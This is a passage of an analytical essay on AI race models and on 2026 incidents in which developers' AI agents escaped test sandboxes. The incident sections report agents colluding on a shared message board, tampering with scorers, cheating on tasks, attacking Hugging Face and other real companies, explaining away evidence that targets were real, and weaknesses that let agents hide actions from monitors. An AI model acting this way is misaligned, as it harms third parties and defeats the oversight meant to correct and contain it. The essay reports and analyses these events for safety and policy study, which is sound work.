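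If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader and the runner-up can both see how large the lead is. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it with a level just under 0.2. That gives the runner-up a payoff of almost 0.2, while a win by the leader would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to come down to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake only by taking no precautions and causing a certain disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. This is Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead for safety, except that here enmity determines how much safety the lead allows.

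Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explored lowering enmity by contract. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and its rivals consider the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to an effective 0.625, and a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3. Firms also gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. But the winner might not pay, since it might by then be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. Governments would find it even harder to trust a promise to share military supremacy.

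The finding on information also depends on the teams choosing their safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and resume at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that has pulled ahead of safety knowledge pauses until that knowledge or its rival catches up. When the danger is intermediate, either racing or this kind of pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

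Suppose two equally advanced firms would increase their profits by 20 percent a year if both raced at full speed, and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace is then better for both if racing exposes them to a yearly risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10 percent.

Openness helps in this model because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which gives it more reason to break away. Governments and AI companies watch each other for years and can react, so this model seems the better guide for disclosure rules, although it concerns firms that maximize profits. Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that their results might carry over to the United States and China.

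### How bad a failure has to be

Armstrong and his co-authors fix the value of a disaster at zero, so it can never be worse than losing to a hated rival. A small calculation shows what changes if it can. The numbers in it are illustrative and not estimates of anything. A country's expected value from a race is

p[a − (1 − a)C] + (1 − p)[bv − (1 − b)C]

The first part covers the races that the country wins, and the second part covers those it loses. The country wins with probability p. Its own system is aligned with probability a, and its rival's with probability b. Winning with an aligned system is worth 1 to the country, and a rival's win with an aligned system is worth v. C is the harm from a misaligned system, which for now strikes both countries, whichever one built the system.

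Suppose a country has a 0.6 chance of being first and a 0.95 chance that its system is aligned if it is careful, and chances of 0.8 and 0.85 if it hurries. The rival's system is aligned with probability 0.85 in both cases. An aligned win is worth 1 to the country if it wins and 0.2 if the rival does, and a misaligned win by either side is a loss of C. The country's expected payoff is then 0.638 − 0.09C if it is careful and 0.714 − 0.15C if it hurries.

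If a misaligned system is useless but harmless, C is zero, and speed is better, by 0.714 to 0.638. Hurrying triples the chance that the country's system fails, but the country loses only the prize when that happens, and the additional wins more than make up for the additional failures. The two strategies are equal at a C of about 1.27, where the harm from a failure is somewhat greater than the benefit of a victory. At C = 3, care is clearly better, by 0.368 to 0.264.

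So the Center for AI Policy's claim that a misaligned AI is useless does not by itself give a country in a close race a reason to slow down. If the worst outcome is that the country ends up with nothing, hurrying may be right. The case for caution depends on a possible failure that would leave the country worse off than that.

How much worse depends on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Harm (C) above which care is better |
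|---|---|
| None | 1.27 |
| The harm falls only on the builder, and a rival's failure is worth 1 to the other country | 0.51 |
| A rival's aligned win is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.42 |
| The rival's system is aligned with probability 0.7 instead of 0.85 | 2.73 |

Caution can become worthwhile sooner for a self-interested country when the harm stays inside its own borders, even though global harm is worse for the world. When the harm is global, a careful country that loses the race still suffers from its rival's mistakes, so hurrying raises the total risk of disaster only from 9 to 15 percent. When the harm is local, hurrying raises the country's own risk from 3 to 12 percent, and a failure by the rival benefits it. Economists call a risk that people impose on others an externality, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a separate component of the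 incentive to race, alongside impatience and the contest for first place.

The bottom row shows how one country's risk-taking encourages the other's. If the rival takes more risks, its victory becomes more dangerous, so the country has more reason to win and less to lose by taking risks itself. It will now hurry even if it thinks a disaster would do more than twice as much harm as a victory would do good.

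### When a state would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues also let the harm exceed the prize. They ask when it is in a state's own interest to stop racing towards superintelligence. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. The model has four variables: the frontrunner's lead (Δ), the winner's advantage over the loser (W, from 0 to 1), the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence (C), and technological uncertainty (σ).

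Roussel and his co-authors assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 percent, while one that wins after pausing is perfectly safe. They take the 15 percent from surveys. In one, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, and in an older one the respondents put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The surveys were about advanced AI in general, not about how much racing adds to the danger, so 15 percent is more a reasonable placeholder than a measurement.

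If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. This gives equal states even odds, and the frontrunner's chance approaches certainty as its lead grows. A state that races while its rival pauses shifts the lead by 0.15 in its favor and gives up the same amount of safety. With σ at 0.1, this raises an equal state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

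The states' choices depend mostly on C. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ still at 0.1, the formulas in the preprint's appendix give three ranges. Below a C of about 1.6, both race, even if they know that racing may end in ruin. Roussel and his co-authors call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in the world they call Trust, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses but races if the other races. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both pause regardless. If σ is 0.2, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances by less. The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures the role of luck in the race.

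In the fourth world, Subversion, the frontrunner is cautious and the laggard is reckless. If the frontrunner's lead is 0.3, twice what the laggard gains by racing, then racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent, and the laggard races as long as C is below about 3.9. The frontrunner still pauses, because although racing too would raise its chance of winning from 82 back to 95 percent, 15 percent of those wins would fail.

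The frontrunner makes this choice even if C is zero. A large lead therefore reverses the result of the worked example. The country will probably win even if it takes care, so the uselessness of a misaligned system is alone enough reason to do so. How far this applies to the United States depends on the size of its lead.

What the preprint calls a pause is closer to slow and careful development, because a pausing state can still win, and if both states pause, one of them ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. Under an actual moratorium nobody would get the prize, so the preprint's conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest needs a separate calculation.

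Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' view of C is moving in the right direction. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that governments later founded. This is fair evidence that people worry more than they used to. But the result depends on how large a government considers the harm relative to the value of victory, and the evidence doesn't show whether it considers the harm half as large or ten times as large.

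### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who think a race is inevitable have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Promises to stop do little to prevent this, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its word. In a trust dilemma, which has the incentives of the Trust world, each side does best to race if its rival races and to hold back if its rival holds back, so two sides that trust each other have no reason to cheat.

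Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They then argue that if these assumptions hold, the race is extremely dangerous for whoever is winning it.

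A nuclear-armed rival that saw the leader building an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage might attack the data centers before the system was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. If the rival could steal the system instead, the leader would lose its lead. A system that can overwhelm every army can also overwhelm its owner's, so loss of control would be as bad as defeat. It would also be more likely, because the advantage can only be decisive if capability jumps faster than rivals can follow, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Finally, the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it beat China.

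To illustrate the dilemma, the paper gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification of a treaty could work even if it were far from perfect.

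This result depends on valuing a solitary victory at 2. A government that expects to keep control of its system, and doubts that anyone would dare to attack, might value it at 12. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that a decisive weapon would make loss of control more damaging. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and without knowing that, we can't say whether winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint. In the terms of the preprint by Roussel and his co-authors, they are arguing that C is high enough to leave the world of Preemption.

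Rendall and colleagues also describe a case in which a rational state races. Suppose the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back, which it considers just as bad. It will go ahead unless someone convinces it that China would hold back too. They think that a future race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable.

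Arms control is rare partly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, since its civilian and military uses look alike. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it needs enormous data centers that satellites can see. That is doubtful as long as companies work towards superintelligence by improving the models they sell to the public. Katzke and Futerman also say that arms control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

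### People and language models in a race game

All these results describe what perfectly rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race adapted from theoretical work such as *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, both players choose between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The game runs for at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

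Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the experiment with language models and reported the full payoffs. In a single round, a Safe player earns 1.0 against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player earns 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players share it. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from the rounds. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser keeps its small earnings no matter how often it chose Unsafe.

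These rules reward a little recklessness. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that one choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

Players chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but those in the 90 percent group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60 percent group. Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

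The researchers then searched the data for other explanations. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title. After a round in which both played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Since the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, someone should test them on new players.

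The language models differed far more from one another than from the human average. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17 percent of the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano in 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Claude Opus 5 responded to the danger much more sharply than people did, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

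These rates do not measure how cautious an AI adviser would be in a real race. When Pham and colleagues tested whether another, smaller model understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models' rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points.

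The human results support the basic idea of the race models, that people will endanger their own prize to stay ahead of a rival. But the worst outcome in this game is to end up with nothing, so the experiment covers only the case in which C is zero, where hurrying can be sensible. Nobody has run the version in which the winner can lose much more than the prize.

### What the models take for granted

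In all these races, safety slows the racer because the researchers assumed it would. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability. Roussel and his co-authors set the penalty for pausing at exactly 0.15, and in the laboratory game Unsafe players take longer steps. Bova and colleagues make the assumption explicit when they restate the original model. This work therefore shows what follows if alignment slows a racer, but it can't serve as evidence that alignment does so.

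Whether care is the better choice depends partly on how far it slows the country. In the worked example, care lowers the country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. If it lowered that chance by only 10, care would be slightly better even with C at zero, by 0.716 to 0.714. If alignment makes a system more useful, as some measurements suggest it can, the safest racer may also be the fastest, which would remove the dilemma.

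In these models, racers also know how safe their systems are and can choose the level. Real developers can't set safety directly. They may spend months on precautions that do little, or mistake good behavior in tests for safety. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at the same rate however fast the firms go. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to doubt this. If developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, they have half as long to use it for safety research, so they know less about safety when they reach any given level of capability. Hurrying would then be more dangerous than the models suggest.

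None of the models includes Aschenbrenner's deployment argument, because the winner always gets to use its system. To add it to the worked example, suppose that regulators or generals accept every carefully built system but reject a hastily built one in one case out of five, and that a rejected system is worth nothing. With C at zero, the value of hurrying falls from 0.714 to 0.578, which is less than the 0.638 from taking care. A modest chance of rejection is enough to make care the better choice, even if nobody is ever in danger.

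Finally, in the race models that Armstrong and his co-authors began, trouble comes only after somebody has won. Real developers also run into trouble during the race. An agent that breaks out of a test or attacks another company's computers may do its developer no lasting harm, but a developer that has to stop training for several weeks to deal with it loses some of the time it meant to save by taking less care.

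## How misbehaving agents harmed and delayed their developers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic searched its own tests and found that its models had also attacked real companies. These incidents, and more that came to light in September, are the first practical test of whether a badly aligned system hurts its owner. They test only part of the launch-pad argument because the systems fell short of transformative AI, but they caused delays that outsiders can measure.

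### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so it can decide which safeguards they need. In the test that went wrong, an agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading commercial model at the time. To see what the model could do, OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards that customers' models have.

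The trouble had begun during training in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service and some found a way onto the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't understand what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. From 11 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, the day OpenAI's own alarm finally went off, the agents also gained administrator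 access to one of its research clusters.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents behaved as they did, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to get the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the automatic scorer in case it detected the cheating. The most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. However, OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained the code, so the break-in added nothing to their scores.

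The Center for AI Policy guessed well in 2024 when it imagined an AI that hacks its owner's servers to get a high score. The agents also did some of what Carlsmith's account of power-seeking would predict. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. But Greenblatt and his colleagues found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and nothing in the report suggests that the agents planned anything beyond the test.

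The agents also made things worse by rarely giving up, even on tasks that may have had no solution, and by taking orders from one another. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. One agent hesitated because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, but it treated another agent's post of "GO" as permission. Among the few agents that behaved better, some read the board and refused to take part, and some even took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

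This account of the agents' motives is fairly well supported, but the public knows less about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the outside investigation, which did not cover its safeguards or the intrusion into its own cluster. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier episode in which agents used a German wiki as a message board. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI, and the researchers who discovered the activity inferred that the company had known. OpenAI apparently never disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's own technical report includes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

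### More incidents, at Anthropic and again at OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

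In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and each time it recognized that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

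Agents also misbehaved in other organizations' tests. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Such events are still rare. When Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, it found no comparably severe break-ins beyond the four it already knew about.

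On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching American government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), some agents found developer keys at the Department of Education, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agencies said they had found no damage and no leak of private information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

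Hours after that disclosure, OpenAI announced a second pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces the pause to a different incident, on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new security rules.

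### Was it the fence or the agent?

If the agents got out because of a lapse in containment, the remedy is better containment, and alignment has little to do with it. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation and had followed the exercise's instructions. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, that would make the attacks a mistake rather than misalignment.

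Anthropic has since conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. They also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognize a real system than the copy carrying out the attack.

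Anthropic now describes the conduct as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This counts as misalignment in the loose sense that Shah and colleagues allow, in which an ingrained bias can substitute for knowledge. The model need not have lied to meet that definition, and Anthropic's evidence about the model's internal state is weak on whether it did.

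Most of the incidents needed both kinds of failure:

| Incident | What failed around the model | What the model did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face, July** | Unknown software flaws let agents out, no monitor read their reasoning, and some tasks may have been impossible | Cheated, colluded and attacked a company that some agents recognized as off limits |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Open connection, and a fictional target with a real company's name | Saw that the company was real and did not check whether it had permission |
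| **Claude Mythos 5** | Open connection | Explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
| **Anthropic's research model** | Open connection | Misread the evidence, then stopped when it saw its error |
| **OpenAI, 20 September** | Configuration error | Used the error to get around its limits |

Working sandboxes would have prevented everything in the table. But agents behind the same broken fence behaved differently, and the ones that refused did no harm, so alignment mattered too. In the British test of Mythos 5 there was no open gate to blame, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. (The research model's good behavior may have been luck, since in most of Anthropic's re-runs it continued the attack.)

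A weak sandbox also becomes riskier as models grow more capable, because a model that keeps looking for a way out can escape a sandbox that would have held one that gives up. OpenAI describes an internal model that was supposed to report its results only in the company's chat system. Its predecessors would have stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results publicly.

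### What the incidents cost their owners

OpenAI's losses were larger. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it suspended its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack to its own agents. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research."

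Misalignment was not the only reason for the August pause. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy, in a coming model called Astra. According to Forlini (2026), who covered the pause for Fortune, that policy already committed OpenAI to stop development at this level until it had better protections, and the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Even a perfectly obedient model with such skills would need protection from thieves and criminals, so it is unclear how much of the two-week pause was due to misalignment.

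The September pause is easier to attribute because a misbehaving agent triggered it. It was also broader, covering both the training and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between computers that should have been isolated, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used.

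Some of the effects on OpenAI continued after training resumed. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access and practice on stored copies of web pages. If this makes them worse at using the real web, OpenAI will have lost capability as well as time. It also monitors its agents' reasoning and actions, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. By October, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

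Anthropic lost less time. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the tests and most of this training had resumed by 31 August. It also says that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing most new features. This safety effort slowed product development, but the summer's incidents did not cause it. It began in April, because Anthropic's models had become attractive to steal and its agents had become too capable for its defenses.

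Two of Anthropic's earlier delays came more directly from misaligned behavior in training. In February the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to deal with some that rewarded cheating. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments.

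Anthropic suspects that this cleanup prevented worse incidents. The company has an interest in believing so, but it also ran an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far. Real training mixes such environments with many good ones, so the experiment overstates a model's exposure to them, but it shows that skipping this kind of safety work can produce the behavior that stopped OpenAI's training.

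Preventing an accident doesn't always take less time than recovering from one, but in OpenAI's case it probably would have. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Its two pauses add up to 25 days, though neither stopped all research. Suppose that computing power is a company's only bottleneck and that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Monitoring everything would then add 73 days to a year's work, and monitoring a third of it would add about 24, roughly what OpenAI lost. But OpenAI's pauses fell within about three months, and at that rate it would lose 100 days a year, more than full monitoring would add.

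The incidents also drew official attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment, and argued in his letter for mandatory audits. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but according to Axios that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. So far these inquiries have taken up some of the companies' lawyers' time and brought bad publicity. A binding rule would be a greater threat to a developer, but President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

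### What the companies kept

OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed in business after these incidents. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported two days earlier that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's customers want to buy the same skill that made its agents dangerous to Hugging Face.

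Revenue appears to have grown throughout the affair, though the most striking figures come from unnamed sources. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), Axios cited such sources for that figure, up from just over $40 billion reported in mid-August. Growth that fast in six weeks is hard to believe, and the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, the month of its disclosure. Even if both figures are too high, there is no sign that customers left.

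The companies also remained among the leading developers. In late November an Anthropic model still ranked first among public models. Hugging Face was the victim, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The launch-pad argument applies only if a system can defeat its operator's safeguards and do more damage than its work is worth. In July, OpenAI's agents met the first condition for a while. They escaped their sandboxes and took over part of the company's research infrastructure, which the Center for a New American Security had thought 2025 models could not do. But the damage they did came nowhere near outweighing the value of their work. OpenAI lost weeks of some kinds of training, but it lost no customer data and its products kept running.

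### One model held back, another released

The deployment argument has more support. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted in 2023, since OpenAI had a more capable model ready to sell but could not release it because of how it behaved.

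But he expected the pressure to come from boards, employees, the public and the security establishment. No regulator forbade the release, and the White House was arguing for speed. OpenAI did have to consider reporters, senators and its own recent embarrassment, so outside opinion may have mattered a lot even though no outsider could block the release.

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case for the argument. OpenAI released it although its reasoning had become harder to monitor and it often recognized tests. Both make it harder to know whether a model is aligned, because developers learn less from obscure reasoning and from tests the model recognizes. If developers needed an alignment solution clear enough to produce broad agreement, as Aschenbrenner argued, OpenAI would have had to hold back Astra too.

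OpenAI seems to have handled the two models differently because of the kind of evidence it had. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests, and OpenAI acted on the failure. The tests became less informative for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that blocks models with known faults favors developers who fix those faults, but also models that hide them well. Aschenbrenner's argument needs a stricter rule that blocks a release on doubt alone.

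OpenAI gave only a handful of partners access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. This restriction guards against misuse by customers. It would be just as necessary if Astra were perfectly aligned, so it doesn't support the deployment argument.

A company's release decisions are also weak evidence of how it uses its models internally. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The September pause is more relevant because OpenAI was unwilling to use its most advanced models even inside the company for 11 days. This is the strongest form of the deployment argument, since it applies even to a developer with no customers to convince. However, OpenAI was worried about whether it could contain the models, and it restarted them once it had improved containment rather than waiting for proof that they were aligned.

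### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI has promised to continue slowing or stopping development of any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and it warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. But the leading companies' safety policies also take competitors into account.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, much as a leader in the race models can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

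OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a different trigger. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

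Both clauses are defensible. If a reckless rival is going to release a dangerous system anyway, a careful company that stops may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But each company can cite the other as the reckless rival, and the rival that triggers the clause need not be American.

The events of 2026 did not test this. OpenAI paused twice without any agreement that its competitors would do the same, which suggests that companies will accept some delay on their own. But the pauses were short, and the first came during the same summer weeks when Anthropic had suspended part of its own training. Nobody knows how long either company would have paused while the other pulled ahead. Anthropic says the industry needs a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for in September.

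### What a few weeks say about transformative AI

A delay of 11 or 14 days would decide a race only if the rivals were almost level. The incidents show that neglecting alignment can slow a company, contrary to the assumption in the race models that safety work only slows development. They don't show that a more capable misaligned system would ruin its owner. OpenAI's losses stayed small because it eventually noticed what its agents were doing, could shut them down, and had time to repair its systems before trying again.

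The developer's alarm went off eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack, made it public. Monitoring has improved since then, but it still has gaps. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the summer's transcripts, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. A separate set of live monitors did catch such behavior reliably. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

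It is also uncertain whether the models are becoming better behaved. When Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions roughly 30 percent of the time. They acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

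A pause may also set a developer back further as AI takes over more of the research. When OpenAI suspended its most advanced models in September, human researchers could go on working. If those models did most of the research, suspending them would stop most of the company's progress, including its work on alignment. A pause would then set the company back most when its agents had the most opportunity to do harm.

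## What alignment training does to a model's abilities

In the race models, a careful developer ends up with a weaker system than a careless one. Researchers can check part of this assumption by comparing a single AI model's abilities before and after alignment training. The results depend heavily on what kind of alignment they train for and how well they do it.

### Training from human feedback

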